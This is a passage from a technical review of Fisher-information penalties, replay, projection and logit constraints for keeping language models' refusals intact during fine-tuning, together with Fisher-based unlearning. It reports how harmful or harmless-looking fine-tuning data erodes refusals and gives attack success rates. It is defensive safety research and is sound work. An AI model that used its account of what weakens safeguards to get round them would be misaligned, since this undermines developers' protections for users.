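The second condition makes the first term almost disappear when multiplied by F^½P, and the third condition keeps the second term from disappearing. With μ for the largest eigenvalue of F and C for a constant, the result is

‖F^½ P (θ(t) − θ∗)‖ ≥ (c/2) t² − ζ√μ t − C t³

The safety loss is at least half the square of this length, up to an error discussed below. Where the t² term dominates, this lower bound is about (c²/8) t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

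The bound depends on several assumptions. The aligned model must reproduce the ideal distribution of safe answers, so that small changes have no first-order effect on the safety loss, though the team shows that a quadratic lower bound near θ∗ is enough. Training must follow the plain gradient, but Adam rescales each weight's update and ordinary batches add noise. Training must also last long enough for the drift to outgrow the initial overlap, but briefly enough for the expansion to hold.

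### A gap in the fourth-power bound

The proof also does not establish the fourth-power bound. The quadratic estimate of the safety loss has an error of third order in the distance moved, and that distance is proportional to t. The error is therefore of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

The two-weight model gives a counterexample to the bound. Let the old behaviour be ab = 1, with reference weights (1, 1), and let the fine-tuning loss be ½(a² − b² − ½)². The first gradient is (−1, 1), which lies along the null direction, and the coupling c is 2. All three conditions hold, so the bound implies an old-task loss of at least about t⁴/2. But gradient flow on this loss multiplies a and divides b by the same factor, so ab stays at 1 and the old-task loss never rises.

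The path bends into the direction that was sensitive at the start, as the drift theorem requires. But the sensitive direction turns at the same time, and the movement does no harm. An appendix to the theory allows for turning only if the coupling is stronger than the turning, which is not the case here.

The fourth power is still the natural rate when the first update lies along a null direction. Both the coupling and the curvature of the outputs along g contribute to the damage, and the two can cancel. The three conditions therefore describe one way safety can fail, but they do not make failure inevitable.

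The law also does not describe a whole fine-tuning run. If damage grew with the fourth power of the number of steps throughout, the first 25 of 200 steps would cause about 0.02 per cent of it. In a subset of Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 percentage points, 9 of them by step 25. Compliance differs from the safety loss, and a fourth-power phase might have occurred before step 25, but it would have been brief.

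### What the overlap score measures

The February team tested two parts of the theory. To test the first condition, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and used random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fell off sharply. The small sample guarantees part of this drop, as it did for Guo and colleagues' matrices.

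They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each run. The score is δᵀFδ for the final weight change, calculated after the same random projection, so it is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. An AI judge rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1, harmless, to 5. The average ratings were:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
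|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

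When the team trained all the weights, the score separated the bad advice and the openly harmful answers from the first three datasets. It did not clearly separate Alpaca Top 100, a set of harmless-looking examples that other researchers had chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. This is the most awkward failure for the theory, which is meant to explain damage from harmless-looking data. The team suggests that noise from the projection or the variety of the examples may explain it.

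The overlap score also poorly predicted how much school mathematics would damage Qwen's refusals. The team describes the overlap for its benign datasets as much lower, yet mathematics did almost as much damage as Alpaca Top 100. The score was therefore better at sorting datasets by how harmful their contents were than at predicting the damage they caused.

With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. The team suggests this may be because LoRA adds new leading directions to the weights, or because the score needs second-order terms.

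The experiments do not test the drift. The score uses the weight change measured after training, so it cannot show whether the weights moved straight into the sensitive directions or bent towards them. For the same reason, a developer cannot compute it before training. The team did not measure the safety loss over time, the turning of the sensitive directions or the coupling c, which they consider to require too much computation.

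Estimating c may take less compute than they suggest. Computing Hg takes one multiplication by the Hessian, which requires about as much compute as a few gradients, and Granziol and Juarev have done this in a model with 120 billion parameters. The inner products of Hg with 100 safety gradients would then give an estimate of c, although numerical error from 16-bit arithmetic could be a problem. Comparing the estimate with the measured damage for each dataset would test the theory much more directly.

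### Separate or shared directions

The few directions in which a safety Fisher is concentrated could also matter for mathematics or for following instructions, so the concentration does not show that safety has directions of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found extensive overlap of this kind in five language models. They took the main directions in which alignment training had changed each weight matrix, fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

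In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top quarter of the alignment directions preserved 43 per cent of the gain in mathematical performance and 46 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter preserved about 20 per cent of each. The alignment directions therefore made both kinds of update more effective. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, both mathematical performance and harmfulness fell.

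Llama-2 7B fits this conclusion less well. In that model, the top quarter preserved 36 per cent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 per cent for a random quarter. For the gain in mathematics, the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. This suggests that the directions were somewhat more specific to safety in Llama-2 7B, though the comparison is rough because the mathematics scores are rounded to whole percentage points.

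Another comparison gives clearer evidence that safety shares a region of weight space with other abilities. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful one. If safety had its own region, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both would change the weights there, in opposite ways.

These results are compatible with a concentrated Fisher matrix. Ponkshe and colleagues' directions show where training moved the weights, whereas a Fisher matrix shows where moving them would change the outputs. Their subspaces are also far larger than the effective rank of the safety Fisher, which Guo and colleagues estimate at 8. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, even the smallest subspace Ponkshe and colleagues tested, 1 per cent of the row directions, has about 160,000 dimensions. A narrow safety-specific subspace could therefore lie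 inside a much larger shared one without affecting the averages.

A direct test would compute vᵀFv, where v is a leading eigenvector of the safety Fisher and F is a Fisher matrix for ordinary tasks. If these values were high, a penalty that protects refusals would also restrict useful learning. Guo and colleagues compare the eigenvalues of the two matrices but not their eigenvectors.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and useful prompts produce overlapping patterns of activity inside the model. This can be true even though Cao and colleagues' classifiers are accurate, because two sets of points can vary along almost all the same directions and still be separable along one other direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist within a given model, but they deny that this establishes a safety subspace that both survives fine-tuning and can be edited without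 affecting other abilities.

### What a matrix fixed at the aligned weights can foresee

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned afterwards. A Fisher matrix supplies some of the information that such tests miss. In the two-weight model, for example, (2, ½) and (½, 2) give identical outputs, but their Fisher entries show that a small change in the weight *a* would do more damage at (½, 2). A fixed safety Fisher can therefore give a useful estimate of the damage when the weight change is small and known and the prompts are like those in the reference data.

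The drift theorem shows that checking only the first gradient is not enough, because the fine-tuning path can later bend into directions that were already sensitive at θ∗. This bending depends on the fine-tuning loss, so it cannot be predicted from the Fisher matrix at θ∗ alone. The theorem does not undermine a penalty built on that matrix, because the penalty applies to movement in those directions whenever it happens.

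A fixed matrix cannot account for later changes in the sensitivities. If the 11.2-fold rise that Guo and colleagues measured reflects a real change in geometry, the penalty under the original matrix along the new leading direction in that block is at most 9 per cent of the penalty under the new matrix. The original matrix also penalizes changes to confident refusals only lightly, which causes a related error even if the geometry stays the same.

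A developer can look for both problems during training by recomputing the matrix or by comparing the model's answers to harmful requests with its old ones. Checking with Cao and colleagues' classifier takes less compute, since it requires only one pass through the model per request and no generated answer. Within each of their eight models, fine-tuned versions with less separation remaining just before the answer tended to have lost more refusal, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93.

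## Fisher penalties tested in safety fine-tuning

To preserve a model's refusals with a Fisher penalty, a developer must choose the reference weights, the reference data, the estimate of the Fisher matrix and the penalty strength λ before training. These choices determine what the penalty protects. They also make published results hard to compare, because a poor result may come from the penalty itself or from one bad choice.

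### Choosing what to protect

The natural reference weights for the penalty are those the model had just after safety training. If later fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, a penalty centred on the latest weights preserves the weakened refusals.

If the reference data contain only refusals, the penalty does not protect the model's answers to harmless requests, so fine-tuning can make the model refuse more of them with little increase in the penalty. General text gives refusals little protection because it contains few of them. If one reference example in a hundred is a refusal, a weight that matters only for refusals gets a hundredth of the score it would get from refusals alone. A mixture covers both, but its proportions determine how heavily the penalty counts lost refusals relative to lost skills.

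The penalty also preserves any mistakes the model makes on the reference data. Suppose safety training has left a model refusing to explain how to kill a stalled computer process, and the developer adds that request to the reference data with a helpful answer as its label. The empirical Fisher penalizes any change in the loss on that answer, including an improvement that would correct the refusal. The penalty may even be strong, because the model gives the helpful answer a low probability, so the example has a large gradient and a large influence on the matrix.

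The empirical Fisher gives almost no weight to correct, confident refusals, so a penalty strength λ that suits one safety-trained model may have almost no effect on another that refuses more confidently.

The roles are reversed when the penalty is used to protect capabilities while the model learns to refuse. The reference weights are those of the model before safety training, and the reference data are ordinary tasks. A small sample can represent refusals fairly well because they resemble one another, but no sample covers everything a general model can do. The developer must also keep the model's old answers to harmful requests out of the reference data, or the penalty will work against the safety training.

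*Act on What You See* (2026) describes a trial of an EWC penalty on a robot that moves among people. The robot first learns considerate social behaviour. A second stage then teaches it to slow down or stop when the recorded future contains a collision, while the penalty protects what it learned in the first stage. The diagonal Fisher comes only from safe frames, so the penalty is not meant to preserve the habit of driving on in dangerous ones, which the second stage has to change. It can still interfere with that change, because the same weights may control speed in both situations. Both stages use the same LoRA adapters, so the penalty avoids the degenerate Fisher matrix of a newly created adapter.

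### EWC against replay, distillation and merging

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested EWC and five other continual-learning methods on protecting refusals. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on school mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews, or programming. The alternatives to EWC were:

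- Dark experience replay (DER), which stores refusals with the safety-trained model's logits and penalises squared changes in those logits.
- A-GEM, which computes the current gradient of the loss on stored refusals and removes the part of an update that opposes it.
- Refresh Learning, which trains on stored refusals and adds an unlearning step scaled by the inverse of the safety Fisher.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a form of distillation that keeps the model's last hidden state close to its old value on the new task's own data.
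- MagMax, which merges models by keeping, for each weight, the largest change that any stage of training made.

The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the score on the new task, both as percentages.

| Method | Maths: attacks | Maths: score | Sentiment: attacks | Sentiment: score | Code: attacks | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
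| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

EWC preserved refusals worst on the mathematics task and learned least on the programming task. A poor choice of λ could explain the mathematics result. EWC lost only one point of accuracy there, so a stronger penalty might have preserved many more refusals with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

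The programming result is harder to explain in this way. The model trained with EWC solved 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 for A-GEM, and still had the higher attack success rate. A weaker penalty would probably have let the model learn more programming but lose more refusals, and a stronger one would have done the reverse, so neither change would be likely to bring EWC level with A-GEM on both measures. Part of the problem may be how the penalty treats the adapter, since the published formula does not show whether it covers the full weights or the adapter's factors.

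Refresh Learning's unlearning step moves the weights furthest in the directions where the safety Fisher is smallest, which are the ones a Fisher penalty constrains least. Attacks still almost never succeeded, but each iteration also trained on stored refusals, which would have corrected any damage.

DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning had access to refusals throughout fine-tuning, and EWC did not. Being able to discard the reference data after computing the matrix is supposed to be EWC's advantage, but it saves little space when the data are refusals. DER used 250 stored refusals in the mathematics test, and in a version with harmful examples mixed in, cutting the number to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent. Fifty refusals take up far less space than the importance score and old value that EWC stores for every protected weight.

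Alssum and colleagues then made 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data harmful. They did not run EWC in this setting, so their results do not show how well it preserves refusals when the data directly contradict them. Across the three tasks, attack success rates were 77 to 87 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 7 to 17 per cent with A-GEM, and 2 to 6 per cent with DER. With 30 per cent harmful data on the mathematics task, DER's rate was still only 4.8 per cent.

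The results for LwF need more caution because its attack success rates in the main tables are the same with clean data as with 10 per cent harmful data (2.7, 2.1 and 4.3 per cent), which looks like a copying error. With 20 per cent harmful data, the rate on mathematics rises to 55.6 per cent.

After training on the partly harmful data, the DER models also refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 1 to 3 per cent with LwF. DER's stored examples were all harmful requests, so its penalty did not protect helpful answers to harmless ones. A Fisher penalty computed only on refusals would also leave those answers unprotected.

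### Splitting an update by Fisher sensitivity

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use the Fisher matrix to divide each update into two parts. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, works on one layer at a time:

1. Estimate the empirical Fisher F and find its leading eigenvectors, enough to account for about 80 per cent of the trace.
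2. Let P be the projection onto those eigenvectors, and split the update ΔW into PΔW and (I − P)ΔW.
3. Penalise the sensitive part by λ_A‖F^½PΔW‖², which is an ordinary Fisher penalty restricted to the leading directions.
4. Penalise the rest by λ_T‖H^½(I − P)ΔW‖², where H can be the identity matrix or another weighting.
5. Add two penalties for overlap between the parts.

The fourth step addresses the null directions. With the identity as H, the penalty applies to all movement outside the leading directions, including movement that the Fisher matrix does not penalize. If H is itself a Fisher diagonal, weights with zero scores can again change without penalty.

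It is less clear whether the leading directions have much to do with safety. Das and colleagues define F with gradients of the new task's loss, although an appendix describes gradients on "alignment-sensitive tokens". A matrix built from the new task would mainly restrict the directions in which that task pushes the weights, which could preserve refusals simply by slowing learning. Das and colleagues do report that artificial updates along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues reduced refusals more, but that could also happen if refusals and ordinary tasks share many sensitive directions.

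Das and colleagues' benchmark, DriftCheck, has 5,000 harmless prompts and 5,000 harmful ones. It measures drift mainly by how far the refusal rate on the harmful prompts falls after fine-tuning. An aligned Llama 3 model refused 91.3 per cent of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, 71.4 per cent after ordinary LoRA training on summaries, and 92.3 per cent after AlignGuard-LoRA. They call this a 50 per cent reduction in drift, but by these figures AlignGuard-LoRA eliminated the whole 19.9-point drop.

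They also state that removing the Fisher term increases drift by 17 per cent. This figure appears in a question-and-answer appendix but in none of their tables, and another answer there gives 8 to 15 per cent for removing any one component, including the Fisher term. It is also unclear whether the 17 per cent is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. One of their tables gives a drift of 7.4 per cent for a version of the full method. A relative increase of 17 per cent would raise that to 8.7 per cent, still far below the roughly 20 per cent for ordinary LoRA, so the other components would account for most of the reduction in drift. An increase of 17 percentage points would mean that the Fisher term accounts for nearly all of it.

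The formulas raise a more serious doubt about the ablations. One of the overlap penalties is the squared cosine of the angle between PΔW and (I − P)ΔW. Because P is an orthogonal projection, these two parts are always at right angles and the penalty is always zero. Removing it should change nothing, yet Das and colleagues report that drift increases by 11.4 per cent without it. Either the code differs from the formulas or chance variation between runs can produce an effect of that size. Either way, a 17 per cent difference is weak evidence that the Fisher term matters.

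Their component-by-component results for social bias and unnecessary refusals support the same conclusion. Adding the Fisher term alone to ordinary LoRA lowered the rate of unnecessary refusals from 0.11 to 0.10 and a measure of stereotyping from 0.40 to 0.38. Both changes are small, and neither metric covers refusal of harmful requests.

### Comparison with a plain squared-distance penalty

To find out whether Fisher scores help, one has to compare them with a penalty that treats every weight equally:

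(λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

This plain penalty has no null directions. In the model y = abx with reference weights (0, 0), it is positive for the move to (1, 1), while the Fisher penalty is zero. With reference weights (1, 1), both diagonal Fisher entries are 1, so EWC is identical to the plain penalty and works only by discouraging movement in general. The plain penalty's weakness is that it penalizes a harmless change as much as a damaging one of the same length.

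The comparison requires penalties of equal strength, and using the same λ does not ensure this, because the size of the Fisher scores depends on how they are estimated and on the model's confidence. Matching the average score is better, but a few very large scores can dominate an average. A fairer test would try many values of λ for each penalty and compare attack success rates at the same task accuracy. A useful extra control would randomly shuffle the Fisher scores among the weights, which keeps their range and average but removes any information about which weights matter for refusals.

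Neither of the two safety studies isolates the Fisher weighting in this way. Alssum and colleagues compare EWC with methods that differ from it in several respects. Lisa is the closest of these to a plain penalty, since it discourages weight movement without using Fisher scores. With clean mathematics data, the attack success rate was zero for Lisa and 44.8 per cent for EWC, and the task scores were 19.6 and 23.8 per cent. But Lisa also trains on safety examples, which may explain all of the difference in attack success rate.

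Das and colleagues come closer by testing three choices for H, the weighting on the less sensitive part of the update. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Weighting H | Refusal drift, % | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 13.2 | 85.1 |
| Squared gradients | 9.1 | 85.7 |
| Fisher diagonal | 7.4 | 86.3 |

Here the identity is a plain squared-distance penalty, and it did worst on both measures. But all three versions keep the Fisher penalty on the leading directions, and Das and colleagues do not say that they matched the penalty strengths. The last two rows suggest that strength matters. Their drift differs by 1.7 points, although the two versions should differ mainly in how they scale each layer, since averaged squared gradients are the diagonal of the empirical Fisher.

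The evidence for Fisher weighting is better outside safety. EWC beat a penalty applied equally to all parameters in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit tests and in Chen and Garner's tests on language models. Whether this advantage carries over to refusals is uncertain. A model makes many uncertain predictions on ordinary text, which give informative gradients, but when it refuses confidently, its gradients are small and a few unusual examples can easily dominate them.

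### Penalties on outputs

DER measures changes in the outputs at the current weights, so it detects several kinds of harmful weight changes that a fixed Fisher matrix misses. It penalises any change in the logits on a stored prompt, whether the outputs change slowly at first, become sensitive later or respond only when two weights change together. DER does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved on prompts unlike the stored ones.

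DER also handles confident refusals better. Near the reference weights, its penalty depends on JᵀJ, which measures how sensitive the logits are to the weights and does not change with confidence alone. DER therefore protects the margin by which a refusal beats the alternatives, even when the probabilities barely change. This may be one reason it did so much better than EWC. However, DER requires the developer to keep the prompts and logits and run the model on those prompts throughout training.

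In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) penalise squared changes in the logits of a few words typical of refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", at every position in the new task's data. The method doesn't require stored refusals, but computing the original model's logits takes a second pass over each batch. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 23.7 per cent of test requests with adapters of rank 16 and 31.7 per cent with rank 32. The penalty on "I" reduced these rates to 2.9 and 0 per cent. For a Llama-3 model, it reduced them from 13.8 and 14.5 per cent to 3.1 and 1.5 per cent.

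So narrow a penalty works surprisingly well, given that it can miss large changes in the output probabilities. Suppose a reply can start only with "I" or "Sure", with logits of 5 and 0, so that "I" has a probability of 99.3 per cent. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 10 without changing that of "I", the probability of "I" falls to 0.7 per cent, but the penalty is still zero. A KL penalty would catch the change, because the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is 4.9. In Bach and Tran's tests, this evidently did not happen much.

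Bach and Tran also fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples. The harmful response rate for Llama-2 was 62.3 per cent with ordinary LoRA and zero with the penalty. This test is less demanding than it appears, because the data contained nothing useful to learn and a penalty strong enough to block all learning would have done equally well. They generally choose a larger λ for riskier data. A company fine-tuning models on customers' data could do this only if it knew which data were risky.

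The penalty did not prevent useful learning on a set of common-sense reasoning tasks. At rank 16, average accuracy was 67.8 per cent with the penalty and 66.8 per cent without it. At rank 64, accuracy was 70.8 per cent with the penalty but 54.8 per cent without it, apparently because ordinary training became unstable.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a KL penalty on the probabilities of the tokens that matter most for safety, with more weight on the most important ones. This can close the gap in the "Sure" example, as long as the method does not rescale the chosen tokens' probabilities to add up to one. If it does, they can all fall by the same factor without penalty.

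LwF instead constrains the last hidden state, so it covers every possible next word. Like Bach and Tran's method, it applies the constraint only on the new task's data. The model will keep refusing requests that differ from those data only if keeping it stable on one kind of input also keeps it stable on others.

### Frozen weights and null-space projection

The simplest way to protect important weights is to freeze them, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty on changing those weights and no penalty on changing the rest. In 2024, Wei and colleagues identified the safety-critical parts of aligned chat models and restricted changes to them, but low-cost fine-tuning could still stop the models from refusing harmful requests.

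Later work suggests that the choice of coordinates is part of the problem. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) ranked the weights of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B by the size of their gradients on refusals and froze the highest-ranked ones before fine-tuning. They measured safety with direct harmful requests and three methods of bypassing refusals. The average attack score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 with no weights frozen, 34.0 with 10 per cent frozen, 21.4 with 30 per cent and 18.4 with 50 per cent.

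They then rotated each layer's coordinates to match the main patterns in its inputs on safety examples. Freezing 10 per cent of the new coefficients reduced the score to 14.7, lower than the score from freezing half of the original weights. A layer that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the two inputs are always equal on refusals, shows why rotation can help. Freezing w₁ leaves w₂ free to change the output. After rotation, one coefficient controls the sum of the two weights and the other controls their difference. Freezing the sum is enough to preserve the output on refusals, because changing the difference has no effect on the output when the inputs are equal.

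Kim and colleagues' comparison of different frozen shares does not include task accuracy or a baseline that freezes randomly chosen weights, so part of the benefit of freezing half the model may come from training less of it. Freezing also does not protect low-scoring weights that become important during training. Because the ranking relies on gradients, confident refusals can produce misleadingly low scores here too.

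Null-space projection removes the need to choose individual weights. The developer collects the inputs that a layer receives on harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X, and allows only updates with ΔWX = 0. Because the layer's output is linear in W, its output on those inputs stays the same however large the update is. If the updates to every trained matrix satisfy this constraint exactly, the first layer's outputs do not change, so neither do the second layer's inputs, and so on to the end of the network. This is a stronger guarantee than a Fisher null direction gives, since outputs may change along that direction as the step grows.

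The guarantee limits learning by ruling out changes in one layer that a later layer could undo, such as the harmless move from (a, b) = (1, 1) to (2, ½) in the model y = abx. With enough varied prompts, there may be no updates that satisfy the condition exactly. Practical methods therefore allow updates along input directions that vary little in the reference prompts. Like the output penalties, projection offers no guarantee for other prompts.

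In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a projection of this kind with a penalty on internal activity. They apply the projection to the output matrix of a feed-forward block. The penalty keeps features linked to refusals near their old values on harmful prompts. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

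Peng and colleagues argue that neither constraint is enough alone. If h is a layer's input and W its weights, the change in Wh is

WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

Limiting the weight change does not limit the first term, which comes from changes in the layer's inputs. Limiting the change in activity on known prompts still allows weight changes that affect activity on other prompts. The first claim holds only if some weights are unconstrained, because a layer's inputs can change only if something earlier in the network changes.

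They drop the last term as second-order, but it matters most for projection. Suppose h is (1, 0) on the reference prompts and an allowed update adds 5 to the second weight. The output does not change. If training elsewhere then shifts the input to (1, 0.2), the update changes the output by 1. A penalty on activity can limit this delayed damage by keeping Δh small.

In tests on four chat models with seven to nine billion weights, the combined method lowered the average share of harmful answers from 42–66 per cent to 10–24 per cent. Average accuracy on the three new tasks stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. Each constraint worked fairly well alone, but the combination did best on all four models. The main added requirement is a sparse autoencoder, which Peng and colleagues trained on about 100 million tokens. The method must also process harmful prompts at every step.

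Their tests of different learning rates show that this protection depends on small updates. As the rate rose to 0.0001, the share of harmful answers grew from 35 to 68 per cent with the combined method and from 53 to 80 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Exact projection of every trained matrix would have kept the reference prompts safe at any learning rate, so the damage must have come through unprojected weights or the small changes that the approximate projection allows, or have appeared on prompts that the reference data did not represent.

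## Fisher importance in unlearning

Unlearning requires finding the weights to change, which are those that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, whereas a preservation penalty requires finding the weights to protect.

An unlearned model should match the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, call a method exact if its outputs have the same distribution as those of the retrained model, and approximate otherwise. Fisher-based methods are approximate. An unlearned model can meet this standard and still classify some of the forget set correctly. If a developer removes 100 photographs of cats, a retrained model will still recognise most of them because it has learned from the other cats in the data, so an unlearned model that classifies all 100 as ships does not match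 the retrained one.

### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, add random noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. More noise hides more of what the weights record about the forget set, but it also does more damage to the retained behaviour. Take one weight with Fisher entry F on the retain set, and let v be the variance of its noise. The quadratic estimate of the damage is ½Fv, and a bound on the remaining information about the forget set is proportional to 1/v. The best compromise minimises

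½Fv + ½k/v

where k reflects how much the developer cares about removal and how far the trained weights probably lie from the retrained ones. The minimum is at v = √(k/F), so the standard deviation of the noise is (k/F)^(1/4). A weight with an F of 0.0001 gets ten times as much noise as a weight with an F of 1.

If F is zero, the damage term vanishes and the optimal variance is infinite. This is harmless for a weight that has no effect on any output. But in the model y = abx at (0, 0), both diagonal entries are zero, and noise that moves the weights to (1, 1) raises the loss by ½. The full matrix makes the problem worse at (1, 1), where it has no inverse and the formula allows unlimited noise along the null direction. An implementation must cap the noise or add a constant to F, and the noise on the least sensitive weights then depends on the cap or constant, not on the data.

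An appendix to the paper reports that F^(−1/2) worked better than F^(−1/4). If F^(−1/2) is the standard deviation, every weight with a positive score adds the same expected damage, ½Fv, however small its score. A large network has many weights with tiny scores, so the result depends heavily on how accurate those scores are.

The formula also contains no score for the forget set, so a weight that is informative about neither the forget set nor the retained data gets as much noise as one that is informative only about the forget set, although Golatkar and colleagues describe the noise as destroying the second kind. Their theory starts with a Newton step, which moves the weights towards the retrained solution before noise is added. They dropped this step because they found the diagonal Fisher too crude for it, so the method relies on the trained and retrained weights already being close.

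They tested it on a small convolutional network, with three random seeds. The faces are those of ten celebrities.

| Removed data | Model | Error on forget set, % | Error on retain set, % | Test error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images from one CIFAR-10 class | Retrained | 19.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| | Fisher forgetting | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| 100 images of one face | Retrained | 15.3 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
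| | Fisher forgetting | 8.0 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| One whole CIFAR-10 class | Retrained | 100 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| | Fisher forgetting | 100 | 2.6 | 23.7 |

The noise removes roughly the right amount in the first test and too little in the second, and in both it lowers accuracy on other images by several points. Whole classes are easier to remove, but deleting the class from the network's last layer also gives an error of 100 per cent, so that result is weak evidence about what remains in the weights.

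### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, bring in the missing score. They compute one diagonal Fisher on the forget set, F_f, and another on the whole training set, F_D. Weight i changes only if its forget score is more than α times its overall score, and the new value is

θᵢ × min(c · F_D,ᵢ / F_f,ᵢ, 1)

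The constant c sets the strength of the shrinkage. The paper calls it λ, but this report uses λ for the strength of the penalty. Because F_D uses the whole training set instead of the retain set, a developer can compute it once, discard the data and reuse the scores for every later request.

The example below applies the rule to four weights, each initially 2, using the paper's usual settings of α = 10 and c = 1.

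| Weight | F_f | F_D | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.000000003 | 0.0000000001 | 30 | 0.07 |

Weights A and B are equally important to the forget set, but B is also important to the rest of the data, so only A is removed. The quadratic formula predicts that removing A will raise the loss by 0.96 on the forget set and by 0.02 on the training data as a whole.

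With these settings the shrinkage is not very gradual, although Foster and colleagues present it as a gradual alternative to setting weights to zero. A weight with a ratio above 10 passes the test and loses at least 90 per cent of its value, while one with a ratio of 9.9 loses nothing. For face recognition they used α = 50 and c = 0.1, which removes at least 99.8 per cent of each chosen weight.

The forget set's size also limits the ratio F_f/F_D. If the forget set is a share q of the training data, then F_D is q times F_f plus (1 − q) times the retain score, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. At α = 10, the rule cannot select any weight once the forget set reaches a tenth of the data. For a class that makes up 5 per cent of the data, the rule selects a weight only if its forget score is more than 19 times its retain score. Foster and colleagues leave the removal of large subsets as an open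 problem, and this limit is one reason such removal is hard for their method.

### What the ratio fixes and what it leaves

Rescaling a weight multiplies both of its scores by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Multiplying the weight by a fraction also has the same effect at any scale. In the abx model, halving b halves the output at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (½, 2). Dampening therefore treats these three equivalent settings equally, unlike freezing the highest-scoring weight. Dampening still depends on the directions of the axes because both Fishers are diagonal.

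The ratio becomes unreliable when both scores are near zero. Weight D in the table passes the test more easily than C, although neither set of data visibly depends on D. A few unusual examples could have produced its forget score, and a different sample might put the ratio at 3 or 300. If both scores are exactly zero, the weight fails the test and stays unchanged. Fisher forgetting would add unlimited noise to the same weight, and a preservation penalty would let it move freely.

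A ratio can also be high because the model fits the forget set badly. The empirical Fisher grows with the square of the error. If errors on the forget set are three times those on other data, its Fisher scores are all about nine times as high, even when the model uses the weights in the same way for both. If the forget set is 1 per cent of the data, this raises every ratio to about 8, just under the threshold. Small differences between weights would then determine which ones the rule shrinks.

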